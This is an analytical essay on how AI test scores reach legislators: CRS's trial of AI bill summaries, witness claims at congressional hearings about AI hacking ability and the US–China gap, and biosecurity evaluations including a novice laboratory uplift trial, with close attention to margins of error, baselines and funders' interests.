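The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue updated on 20 November 2026, lists about 75 reports, videos and shorter pieces that focus on AI. Ten concern infrastructure such as data centres, but no title in the catalogue mentions benchmarks, evaluation or the testing of models.

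Even so, benchmark scores could well appear in CRS's pieces on AI agents and cyberattacks, on biosecurity or on the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the catalogue leaves out products that deal with AI only briefly. But a staffer preparing for a hearing would have to guess which to open. The catalogue lists titles by date within each subject but doesn't print the dates, so the staffer also can't see how old the evidence might be. It does refer readers to a separate list of CRS experts, and phoning one of them is probably the quickest way to find the right piece.

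A two-page explainer on test scores would fill the gap with little effort. It would also stay current longer than most briefings on AI, since the meaning of a margin of error or a human baseline doesn't change when a company releases a new model. The scores themselves could go in a dated box that CRS replaces every few months.

### The bill-summary test

CRS writes summaries of the bills that members introduce, and it has fallen behind. In March 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House subcommittee that CRS had a "huge backlog" and planned to use five AI models to help with it, FedScoop reported. By March 2026 he was Acting Librarian of Congress, in charge of the library that CRS is part of. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026) called bill summaries the top priority among the library's AI experiments but gave no results for them. He said AI cataloguing tools had reduced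 manual work and improved accuracy, but gave no figures for that either.

The results came out on 25 June 2026, when Donfried testified to the House Administration Committee. CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). She asked for a recurring $1.6 million for a more specialised, confidential model and five data scientists and AI developers.

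Congress could not have learned this from public benchmarks. Leading models score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, but that test is multiple-choice, and a CRS summary has to be good enough to publish under the name of an office that both parties trust. CRS tested models on the task it wanted to hand over, using real bills and its own standards. For a member deciding whether CRS could publish AI summaries without further work, that test has much better construct validity than any general test of language or reasoning, and it gives a clear answer for the models CRS tried.

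The sample is also large enough that chance can't explain such a low result. By the simple formula, a score of 3% on 1,000 bills has a margin of about one point either way. Contamination can't explain it either. CRS publishes its finished summaries, so a model may have seen some of them in training, but that should have raised its score.

### What the 3% leaves open

Even the number of summaries is uncertain. Legis1, a company that sells legislative news and data, reports that CRS generated 3,000 of them. If that figure and the count of 1,000 bills are both right, CRS produced an average of three summaries per bill, although six models summarizing every bill would have produced 6,000. Perhaps each model summarized only some of the bills, or CRS replaced older models as it went along, but the published accounts contain no explanation.

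One model could also have done much better than the overall percentage. Suppose each of the six models wrote the same number of summaries and all the successes came from one of them. That model's success rate would be six times the overall rate, or nearly 18%. This would still be too low for unsupervised use, but it would be a reason to drop the other five models and keep working with that one. A two-year test that ended in 2026 may also include models from 2024, and if the later ones did much better, the average is a poor guide to how well the models CRS could buy now would perform.

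Nor is it clear what the failed summaries got wrong. A summary apparently had to meet all four standards, and such a rule can produce a very low pass rate from middling performance. If a model had a 41% chance of meeting each standard, and the four were independent, its chance of meeting them all would be

0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.028

or just under 3%. A model that met three standards 95% of the time and accuracy only 3% of the time would end up with nearly the same total. The difference matters a great deal to an analyst. Someone can fix a clumsy or one-sided sentence quickly, but if the facts may be wrong, the analyst has to read the whole bill again and the draft has saved very little. Legis1 blurs this distinction by opening its article with the claim that under 3% of summaries met CRS's "accuracy standards", and mentioning the other three only later. A reader could conclude that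 97% of the summaries contained errors, which CRS is not reported to have found.

The accounts of the hearing give no human baseline. CRS presumably reviews its analysts' drafts before publication, and many first drafts might fail the same four standards. The models would be much closer to the analysts if 30% of those drafts passed than if 90% did. It would also help to know how often two reviewers of the same summary agreed, and whether reviewers knew which summaries came from a machine, since that could have made them stricter.

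The conditions of the test are only partly known. Newlen wrote that the library's AI work had so far used only existing public models. He wanted a central platform for training models on the library's own data, with one service for CRS's legislative work and another for cataloguing. Training on that data may well improve the summaries, but nobody has reported a test showing that it does. The prompt also matters, because a test is fairer to a model that receives CRS's style guide and ten good examples than to one that is simply told to summarise the bill.

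Donfried had two reasons to welcome a low score: it supported her request for a better model and her argument that AI is not ready to replace her staff. There is no sign that either reason affected the marking. Still, Congress would normally want to see the data behind a result that an agency cites in a budget request. CRS could release the summaries and marks without exposing any confidential questions, since the bills are public.

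The most useful missing figure is the time saved, which would be more informative for an office with a backlog than the share of drafts that were ready to publish. A draft that fails every standard might still halve the work of writing a good summary, or it might double it. To measure this, CRS could run a small uplift study in which analysts summarise some bills with an AI draft and some without, and a reviewer marks the summaries without knowing which is which.

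### How members and CRS responded

Several members drew conclusions that went beyond bill summaries. Representative Julie Johnson said the result showed that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy, FedScoop reported. That is sensible advice, but a test of one kind of document can't establish how accurate AI is in general. Donfried also generalized from the test when she advised members' offices to come to CRS first because she was not confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis for them. She may be right, but the test she described did not cover answers to constituents' questions.

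CRS has divided the task into smaller steps. Its first idea is a tool to identify which bills are heading for a floor vote, so analysts can summarize those first. This is a better place to start because anyone can check a week later whether the tool was right.

CRS plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot during fiscal year 2027. Legis1 says the comparison will last 12 months. These are products rather than single models, and their makers can change the underlying model at any time, so a score for "Copilot" will mean little unless CRS records the date and, if possible, the version. Giving all five the same bills and publishing the pass rate for each standard separately would also help.

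Congressional staff are already using AI without waiting for the results. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use it, after an amendment summary from her office reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Representative Keith Self's office has built a tool that summarises newly introduced bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts regulatory impact statements, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. CRS could check whether this purpose-built tool does any better than the six models by running it on a sample of its test bills and marking the summaries by the same standards.

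### Questions for members to ask about any score

A research office can turn the eight reporting items into questions and give every member the same list, regardless of their party or whether the score is impressive or alarming. The right-hand column shows how fully the published accounts of the CRS test answer each question.

| Question for any score | Answer for the CRS test |
|---|---|
| Which version of which model was this, on which version of the test, and when? | Six unnamed models over two years |
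| Who ran the test, and did they have a stake in the result? | CRS, which was asking for AI funding |
| How many tasks and runs were there, and what is the margin of error? | About 1,000 bills and perhaps 3,000 summaries, with no margin and no results for each model |
| What prompts, tools and attempts did the model get, and were its safeguards on? | Public models, with no other settings reported |
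| How did people do on the same tasks under the same conditions? | Not reported |
| What is known to be wrong with the test, and could the model have seen the answers? | No faults reported, although CRS's past summaries are public |
| What decision does this score support, and what would it be a mistake to conclude? | The models could not write publishable summaries unaided, but their drafts may or may not save time |
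| What is the latest evidence you included, and what has come out since? | Presented on 25 June 2026, with no end date for the testing |

A House member usually gets five minutes with a witness, which is too little time for eight questions. The first four are about facts the witness may not remember, and the committee can send them in writing before or after the hearing. The questions about people and about the decision are better asked aloud, because a witness who has only repeated someone else's number will find them hard to answer. A member with time for only one question should ask about the decision, then request the evidence that connects the test to that decision.

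## Citing test scores in legislative hearings

Legislators at a hearing can question a witness who cites a test score, which they can seldom do with a report or a speech. This gives them a chance to catch a weak inference before it affects a law. In June 2026, a witness told a House subcommittee that AI's hacking abilities were on trend. He based this partly on a coding benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned four months earlier, and no member asked him about it.

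### Written statements, oral statements and questions

A witness before a committee of the US Congress submits a written statement, summarises it aloud and then answers questions. The written statement can run to many pages and include footnotes. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the official record of a hearing on 17 September 2025, shows the chair telling witnesses to keep their oral statements to five minutes. Five minutes of speech is roughly 700 words, so reading out a fully sourced paragraph on one score, like the 140-word one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, would take about a fifth of the time.

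The witnesses at that hearing swore to tell the truth. An oath deters lying, but a witness who repeats a wrong score in good faith isn't lying, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to check the score against its source. Members' staff can check it beforehand if they have the time and know what to look for.

Written statements enter the record in full, but the printed volume contains only what people said aloud and refers readers to an online repository for the rest. Someone who quotes the volume may therefore have a number without its footnote. Members can also add documents that no witness has vouched for, as Representative Eric Burlison did with Google's own article about its coding agent AlphaEvolve. A writer who cites "evidence to Congress" should therefore say who supplied it.

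Members can also send questions after the hearing. The House Oversight Committee lists one set of these questions among documents that "may be available upon request", so anyone who reads only the transcript could easily miss a correction made in a later answer. UK select committees also publish written evidence and transcripts, but they rarely put witnesses under oath.

Unofficial transcripts appear sooner than official ones but need more careful checking. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, published one three days after the hearing of 4 June 2026, with a warning to check the video before quoting. The transcript has a member referring to "Entropics Methos", meaning Anthropic's Mythos, and a witness referring to "GPT5", where he probably said GPT-5.5. The first error is harmless, but the second could lead readers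 to apply a claim about GPT-5.5 to GPT-5, which was almost a year old.

### Warnings

In September 2025, Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited AI agents' time horizons, the length of tasks they can perform, in a warning to members. He said that, according to the testing group METR, this length doubles every four to seven months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out tasks that take engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes. At that rate, agents would be able to perform tasks that take a full eight-hour working day after two more doublings, in about eight to 14 months.

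His arithmetic is right, since 2 hours 17 minutes doubled twice is just over nine hours. But he didn't tell members that the figure was for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the *International AI Safety Report* gives the best systems of that year a time horizon of 25 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours (480 minutes) takes

log₂(480 ÷ 25) ≈ 4.3 doublings

or about 17 to 30 months at the same pace. A committee preparing for agents that finish a day's work four times out of five would have about twice as long as it had just heard.

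Jack Cable runs Corridor, a company that secures code written by AI. He told the June 2026 hearing that even the best models introduce vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) roughly a third of the time on academic benchmarks, while Corridor's own data showed them in 13% of AI-written code changes. He named no benchmark or model. Both figures may be right, because security benchmarks tend to contain tasks where mistakes are likely, while many changes to real software carry little risk. Corridor also sells a remedy, and Cable said that giving agents the right context had cut vulnerabilities by 60% across its customers. A member would want to know what the company had compared to get that figure.

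Joyce (2026), who leads Google's threat intelligence group, cited no test scores when she warned the same subcommittee in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*. She described incidents instead, including the only confirmed case Google had seen of an attacker using AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. An incident proves that something can happen outside a laboratory, which no benchmark can do. But it doesn't show how often that happens, and Google chose which incidents to describe. Joyce added that attackers get results from less advanced models by wrapping them in purpose-built software, which a test of the model without that software wouldn't reflect.

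Ministers tend to be vaguer about test results than witnesses are. Baroness Lloyd spoke in the Lords of a sharp rise in AI capabilities, but a peer who doubted this would have had to find the AI Security Institute's report before asking about any test.

### Reassurance: a forecast of 87%

Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, used test scores to argue that the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview should not have surprised anyone. Anthropic had introduced the model two months before the hearing and considered it too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Several legislators spoke of it as a break with the past, but Meserole told them that it followed "a longstanding trendline". He is executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google,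 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

He argued that AI was progressing about as fast as experts had predicted and that its hacking abilities were no sudden jump. In early 2025, he said, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real programs, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. By then, Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all scored around 80%. Anthropic then reported a score of 93% for Mythos, which he described as "only slightly above" the projection.

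The forecast came before the results, since the paper first appeared in February 2025. The footnote misdates the forecast to 3 March 2026, when the results already existed. The paper also includes a second, much lower forecast of about 55% for agents with little elicitation. The testimony mentions only the higher one, so members couldn't tell how much of the prediction depended on how people set up the models.

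Whether 80% and 93% are both close to the forecast of 87% depends on whether one compares scores or failure rates. The scores are seven percentage points below the forecast and six above it. But the forecast implied that the best systems would fail on 13% of tasks. The leading models at the start of the year failed on 20%, about one and a half times as many, and Mythos failed on 7%, about half as many. With 500 tasks in the test, the simple formula for sampling error gives 95% margins of about 3.5 points on the 80% and 2.2 on the 93%, so chance can't explain the difference. Someone could also use these numbers to argue that progress fell behind the forecast and then jumped past it within months.

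That story has a weakness too, because scores near the top of this test are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites analyses that estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, so a score of 93% may be close to the highest a model can legitimately get.

### From fixing bugs to hacking

Even a perfect coding forecast would not by itself show how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, the subject of the hearing. It is reasonable to expect the abilities to fix bugs and attack programs to rise together, because both require an agent to read unfamiliar code, run tools and test its work. But SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a description of the fault, while an attacker usually has to find the fault, work out whether it is useful and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

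How far the two abilities can drift apart is clear from a survey in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55%, soon revised to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

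Anyone who had used coding as a proxy for hacking ability would have concluded that it was slightly behind expectations, when it was 20 points ahead. The overshoot doesn't by itself prove a break in the trend. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters never extrapolated past scores, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing alarming results. Most of the respondents were also fairly junior. But the result is hard to reconcile with Meserole's remark at the end of the hearing, as reported by Hendrix, that none of the recent advances had surprised experts working on these issues.

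More direct evidence was already available in May, when AISI reported that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its trend for cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published a week after the hearing, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Meserole could not have known of the index, but he cited AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 elsewhere in his statement.

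### What supports his conclusion

Meserole's list of flaws that AI systems had found in real software is stronger evidence than the coding test, because it concerns hacking itself rather than a related skill and comes from outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2024 an agent in a DARPA challenge found and repaired a flaw in the database SQLite. In late spring 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found 15 zero-days with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that August Google announced that its Big Sleep system had found 20.

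Epoch AI's analysis partly supports him. Most of the tests in its index measure how well a model writes exploits, and no unsaturated benchmark measures how well a model finds flaws in source code. The limited evidence suggests that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had. "On trend" is therefore a defensible description of Mythos's ability to find flaws, but a poor description of its ability to exploit them.

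The counts of 1, 15 and 20 are also hard to compare because they come from different teams searching different software with different budgets. They stop before Mythos, but Cable told the same hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with that model. Neither side can use the rise from 20 to 1,500 in under a year to separate the model's ability from the effort spent searching, because Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and a larger search will find more flaws even if the model is no better.

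Meserole also told members that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, which may be why he turned to a coding test, and that future evaluations should start from realistic threats. For his own example of a cyber score, he wrote that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench. *Section 3*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's published account of the model, reports that the company ran only 35 of the 40 tasks and that Opus 4.6 had already scored 100% on them. If the notes are accurate, Mythos was not the first, and the test could not have shown a jump in ability over Opus 4.6.

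His funding is a reason to check his argument, but not to dismiss it. Every model whose test scores he cited comes from a Forum member. He also recommended strengthening existing information-sharing channels, one of which the Forum runs, rather than building new ones. He disclosed all of this in the statement. The claim that progress is on trend could just as well support stricter rules, because governments have less excuse for being unprepared for a danger they could have predicted. If models can arrive seven months early, his advice to warn officials sooner becomes more urgent.

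The oral version is harder to defend. Hendrix's transcript has him saying that models' ability to "autonomously identify and exploit vulnerabilities" was clearly in line with forecasts from over a year earlier. The only forecast his written statement gives is for a coding test. Someone who only listened would have heard that experts had correctly predicted the growth of hacking ability itself. He could have said this instead, in about half a minute:

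> In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best AI would score 87% on a coding test by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80%, and Anthropic reports 93% for Mythos. AI was finding real software flaws well before Mythos. But the UK's AI Security Institute says the newest models are ahead of its trend for cyber tasks, so AI's hacking ability may be improving faster.

### Rivalry with China

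Witnesses on China tended to state the gap between American and foreign models in months, which is easier to picture than percentage points. Meserole and Cable both did so without naming a test. In Hendrix's transcript, Meserole estimated that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to "four to six months, something like that". The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and Cable said that open-weight models were "a couple months behind".

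Analysts usually measure such a lag by picking a score and counting the months between the first American model to reach it and the first Chinese one. The answer depends on the test and the score they pick. On a saturated test, the lag shrinks to nothing once both countries' models reach the top, even if one country's models are still far better at harder work. The two witnesses were also comparing different groups of models, one foreign and the other open, which only partly overlap. Late in 2025 AISI had estimated that open models were four to eight months behind, so Cable's estimate was at the short end of that range.

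Meserole and Cable each used their estimate to support a policy. Meserole linked the narrowing gap to distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. He wanted clearer antitrust rules so that his members could discuss how to stop it. Cable wanted public money for American open-weight models. The length of the lag does not show what caused it. Distillation may explain part of it, but better chips, more researchers or published methods would also narrow the gap on a benchmark.

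### Doubt about economic effects

On 11 June 2026, a week after the cyber hearing, the Senate Banking Committee received testimony from Rinehart (2026), a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. His testimony, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, was mainly about how little one can infer from good results on a task, and it cited experiments and surveys instead of benchmarks.

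AI has produced large gains on single tasks. In a study of 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant helped agents resolve 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices resolved about 34% more, while the assistant had little effect on the most skilled agents. In three field experiments, developers using AI completed about 26% more tasks. In another experiment, people with AI worked 25% faster on 18 business tasks within the model's abilities, but were 19% less likely to reach the right answer on a task chosen to be beyond them.

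The effects are much smaller across the economy. Surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces found average time savings of 2.8% and no measurable change in pay or employment in any of 11 occupations. A study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no significant effect in small firms.

Simple arithmetic accounts for part of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts 30% off the time for tasks that fill a tenth of the working week. It then saves

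0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

or 3% of the week. Even that raises output only if the worker uses the time for something productive, and it raises pay only if the employer shares the proceeds. Rinehart also points to firms' need to reorganise work and train staff, as factories had to do before electric motors paid off.

He assembled evidence that a commonly assumed link is weak, whereas Meserole inferred hacking ability from a coding test without evidence that the two are linked. He also gave the number of participants in most of the studies, and warned that the well-known finding that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% came from just 16 developers.

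The weakness of Rinehart's evidence is its age. The Danish surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, and several of the experiments used GPT-4, so they describe workplaces before agents were common. Experiments with people take months to run and longer to publish, whereas a benchmark score is available the day a model comes out. A senator could fairly conclude that large economic effects had not yet appeared in the data, but not that the effects would stay small. Rinehart himself asked Congress to prepare for several futures and to pay for better statistics.

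In her testimony about AI bill summaries that same month, Karen Donfried expressed a similar doubt about a single office, and she had the advantage of a test on that work.

### Whether members questioned the scores

No member questioned a test score at the hearing of 4 June. Four members took nine turns of up to five minutes each, asking about water utilities and rural hospitals, government surveillance, chip exports to China, antitrust law and which agency should vet new models. Representative Seth Magaziner said Mythos could help with cyberattacks "in a manner that no other tool has been able to do before". His statement contradicts the claim that progress was on trend, but he didn't ask Meserole about it, and Meserole didn't object.

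Magaziner came closest to a challenge when he responded to Cable's claim that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. He replied, "I don't know", and said that large financial institutions had privately told him they had found thousands of vulnerabilities with Mythos. He was right to test the claim against other evidence, but nobody else in the room could check that evidence.

The format explains some of this. A member's five minutes include the answers, which leaves time for perhaps three exchanges, and members understandably spend them on their districts and pending bills. Meserole also left the numbers out of his oral statement, so only someone who had read pages two and three of his written statement would have known what to ask. But lack of time was not the only obstacle, since Representative Delia Ramirez gave up her third turn near the end, saying she had no other questions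 at that moment.

A member with no technical knowledge could have asked in about ten seconds, "Your forecast was for a coding test. Are the newest models above or below the trend on cyber tests?" That question would probably have brought out AISI's finding. The subcommittee allowed written questions and kept its record open for ten days, so members could also have asked afterwards.

### The eight reporting items

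The table applies the eight items to four of the witnesses. It covers what Hammond and Cable said aloud and what the other two wrote, so Hammond and Cable had far less room to address the items.

| Item | Hammond | Cable | Meserole | Rinehart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | GPT-5, no test date | "The best models" | Models named, forecast misdated | Tools named for some studies |
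| Who ran the test | METR | Unnamed academics and his own company | Anthropic for Mythos, nobody named for the other scores | Researchers named in footnotes |
| Tasks, runs and margin | None | None | None | Sample sizes for most studies, no margins |
| Elicitation | None | The effect of added context, without details | None | Effects of training and tool design in some studies |
| Human baseline | Engineers' working time | A general claim that AI code is safer per line | None | Workers or students without AI |
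| Known faults | None | None | Saturation of cyber benchmarks, nothing on the coding test | Small samples and disputed measures |
| Real-world claim | Agents will soon do a day's work | Software needs protection as it is written | Hacking ability is on trend | Gains on tasks may not reach pay or productivity |
| Evidence cutoff | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated, but dates for some data |

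Hammond could have added the missing success rate to his statement in three or four words. Meserole had ten pages and 28 footnotes, so the five-minute limit can't explain the gaps in his column.

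## Using biology test results in security policy

Meserole's inference from a coding test to hacking ability took one step. The usual argument about AI and biological weapons takes three, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A model scores well on hard biology questions, so it can give a novice useful advice.
2. The novice has useful advice, so he or she succeeds in a laboratory.
3. More novices can succeed in a laboratory, so the risk of an attack rises.

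A policy document that cites only a biology test score leaves the reader to guess whether a model's advice would help someone do the laboratory work. Researchers tested this directly in a 2025 trial with 153 novices, but too few finished for the result to be conclusive.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known score in this debate comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, developed it with support from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole runs. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images. Its writers wanted questions that a web search would not answer and that draw on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually gain by working in a laboratory.

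Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, judged it much more informative than the two other benchmarks that developers used most for biological risk. Many questions in one of those benchmarks resemble science quiz questions. In part of the other, models have to spot errors that the test's makers inserted into published procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

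The Virology Capabilities Test compared models with virologists answering questions in their own fields. TIME's *New Lab Partner* reports that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% "in their declared areas of expertise", and Ho and Berg add that the virologists had internet access. Matching people to questions gives a fairer baseline than asking a specialist in one kind of virus about another. But the experts declared their own expertise, and people from different fields would have answered different questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

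OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, twice the experts' average, and outperformed 94% of them. The 94% is its rank among the experts tested, not its score, and o3 got more than half the questions wrong. If it answered all 322 questions, the simple formula gives a margin of error of about 5.4 points either way, so chance differences in which questions were chosen can't explain its lead. The 94% is also less reliable if few experts took the test. With a panel of 50, for example, it would mean that three people beat the model.

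The experts' low average of 22% is a reason for caution. They presumably still manage to do virology, because at work they can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. The test is therefore good evidence that o3 knows a lot about laboratory problems, but a poor measure of who can get a procedure to work.

### How the score reached policymakers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the 94% figure twice in its section on biological risks, without the scores or the name of the test. Bengio and colleagues attribute the figure to "a recent model" in the key points and to o3 in the body. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of questions the model answered correctly. A chart in the same section plots results on related benchmarks as a percentage of the experts' score. On that scale, o3's score of 44% would appear as about 200%.

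A House subcommittee heard an even shorter version on 17 December 2025. Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told members in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that some models "now outperform expert virologists" on the test, but gave neither the percentile nor a score. She also cited GPQA as showing that models exceed experts in academic subjects including biology, again without numbers.

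Pannu also said that models did not yet outperform experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions, and that agents still needed significant development before they could work as independent computational biologists. This gave members a more balanced picture than the virology result alone, but without scores, members could not tell how far the models trailed the experts.

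Her recommendations did not depend heavily on the virology score. She asked Congress to fund CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to track models with benchmarks and evaluations, which makes sense if the danger is uncertain. She also asked for a law on gene synthesis, the commercial production of DNA to order, which would be useful even against an attacker who had never used AI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* attributes concern about misuse to "some researchers" and lists options for Congress, from oversight of voluntary standards to new legislation. Neither helps members of Congress judge whether those researchers are right.

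### From good answers to good plans

Experiments with people are better evidence that a model gives useful advice than the model's own test score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The AI Security Institute also found that AI raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol. Participants in both studies produced answers or plans but did not have to carry them out.

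Earlier uplift studies had less clear results. Bengio and colleagues report that these studies found small effects or none, generally without statistical significance, and that their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. The best-known studies, which the RAND Corporation and OpenAI published in 2024, tested planning and information gathering.

Bengio and colleagues contrast these with a newer "real-world uplift study" in which AI gave substantial help, citing Anthropic's own account of Claude Opus 4. Calling the study "real-world" is generous, because Ho and Berg use it as an example of uplift studies, which they say are often text-based and don't measure hands-on skill.

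Anthropic's biology test result was hard to interpret. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic would have considered a fivefold increase with AI a sign of "significant additional risk". That would be a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic published neither the scale nor the marking scheme. It had a reason to withhold details about weapons, but disclosing the highest possible score would pose little risk.

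### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

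Both groups had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. They then worked on harmless tasks for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who marked the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

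Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power to detect a real effect. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The trial did find no significant difference, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that AI does not help.

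Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports this as 16 of 17 steps. The summary may count the steps differently, so a briefing should say which version it uses.

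After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, which runs from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Under the model, the probability of any benefit is 85.5%, so a modest benefit is the best guess, and an average effect much above 2.6-fold is unlikely.

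The interval for the plain comparison of 4 with 5 completions, 0.24 to 2.62, has the same upper limit as the interval for the 1.42 estimate, so it is worth checking which one a source quotes. The model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), so it would be a mistake to cube 1.42 for three tasks and report a nearly threefold effect. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, the 1.32 estimate would mean that about 9% of novices finish, or between 5% and 15% across the interval.

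The trial's results could also overestimate or underestimate a real attacker's chances of success. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, which made success easier. But the participants had only eight weeks, and many used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may also do better, and nobody is known to have repeated the trial with models from 2026.

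A minister's briefing could put it this way:

In a 2025 trial, 4 of 77 novices who could use AI and 5 of 76 who had only the internet completed a set of harmless laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Too few finished to show whether AI helped. The researchers' best estimate is that AI helped modestly on each task, but it may not have helped at all. The trial did not test newer models, trained scientists or how hard it is to obtain a laboratory.

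### The study that was pending

The trial by Hong and colleagues is almost certainly the study of novices that Bengio and colleagues listed as unfinished in their safety report. They wrote that the Frontier Model Forum had jointly funded the study but that the results had not yet been reported. The Forum's announcement describes a large laboratory study, funded with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, that would compare novices using AI with novices using only the internet. Hong and colleagues name both funders and the Packard Foundation. Their paper is dated 18 February 2026, 15 days after the safety report came out, so a document that repeats the report's account of the evidence should add the trial.

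The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models that the trial tested, helped fund the trial and promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the findings before publication. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on that board, which authorised publication, and Meserole is among its listed members. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main measure in advance and published their code, which would make it hard to bias the result unnoticed.

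### From a laboratory to an attack

No experiment can measure the last step in the argument, so the evidence for it is judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to forecast the trial's results and the risk of a catastrophe. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, although the groups were too small to establish that virologists are worse forecasters.

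The same people put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, meaning one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, at a median of 0.3%. After learning the results, 65 of them answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%. Thirty of the 65 kept their original forecast, and most of the others lowered theirs. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI raised completion from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

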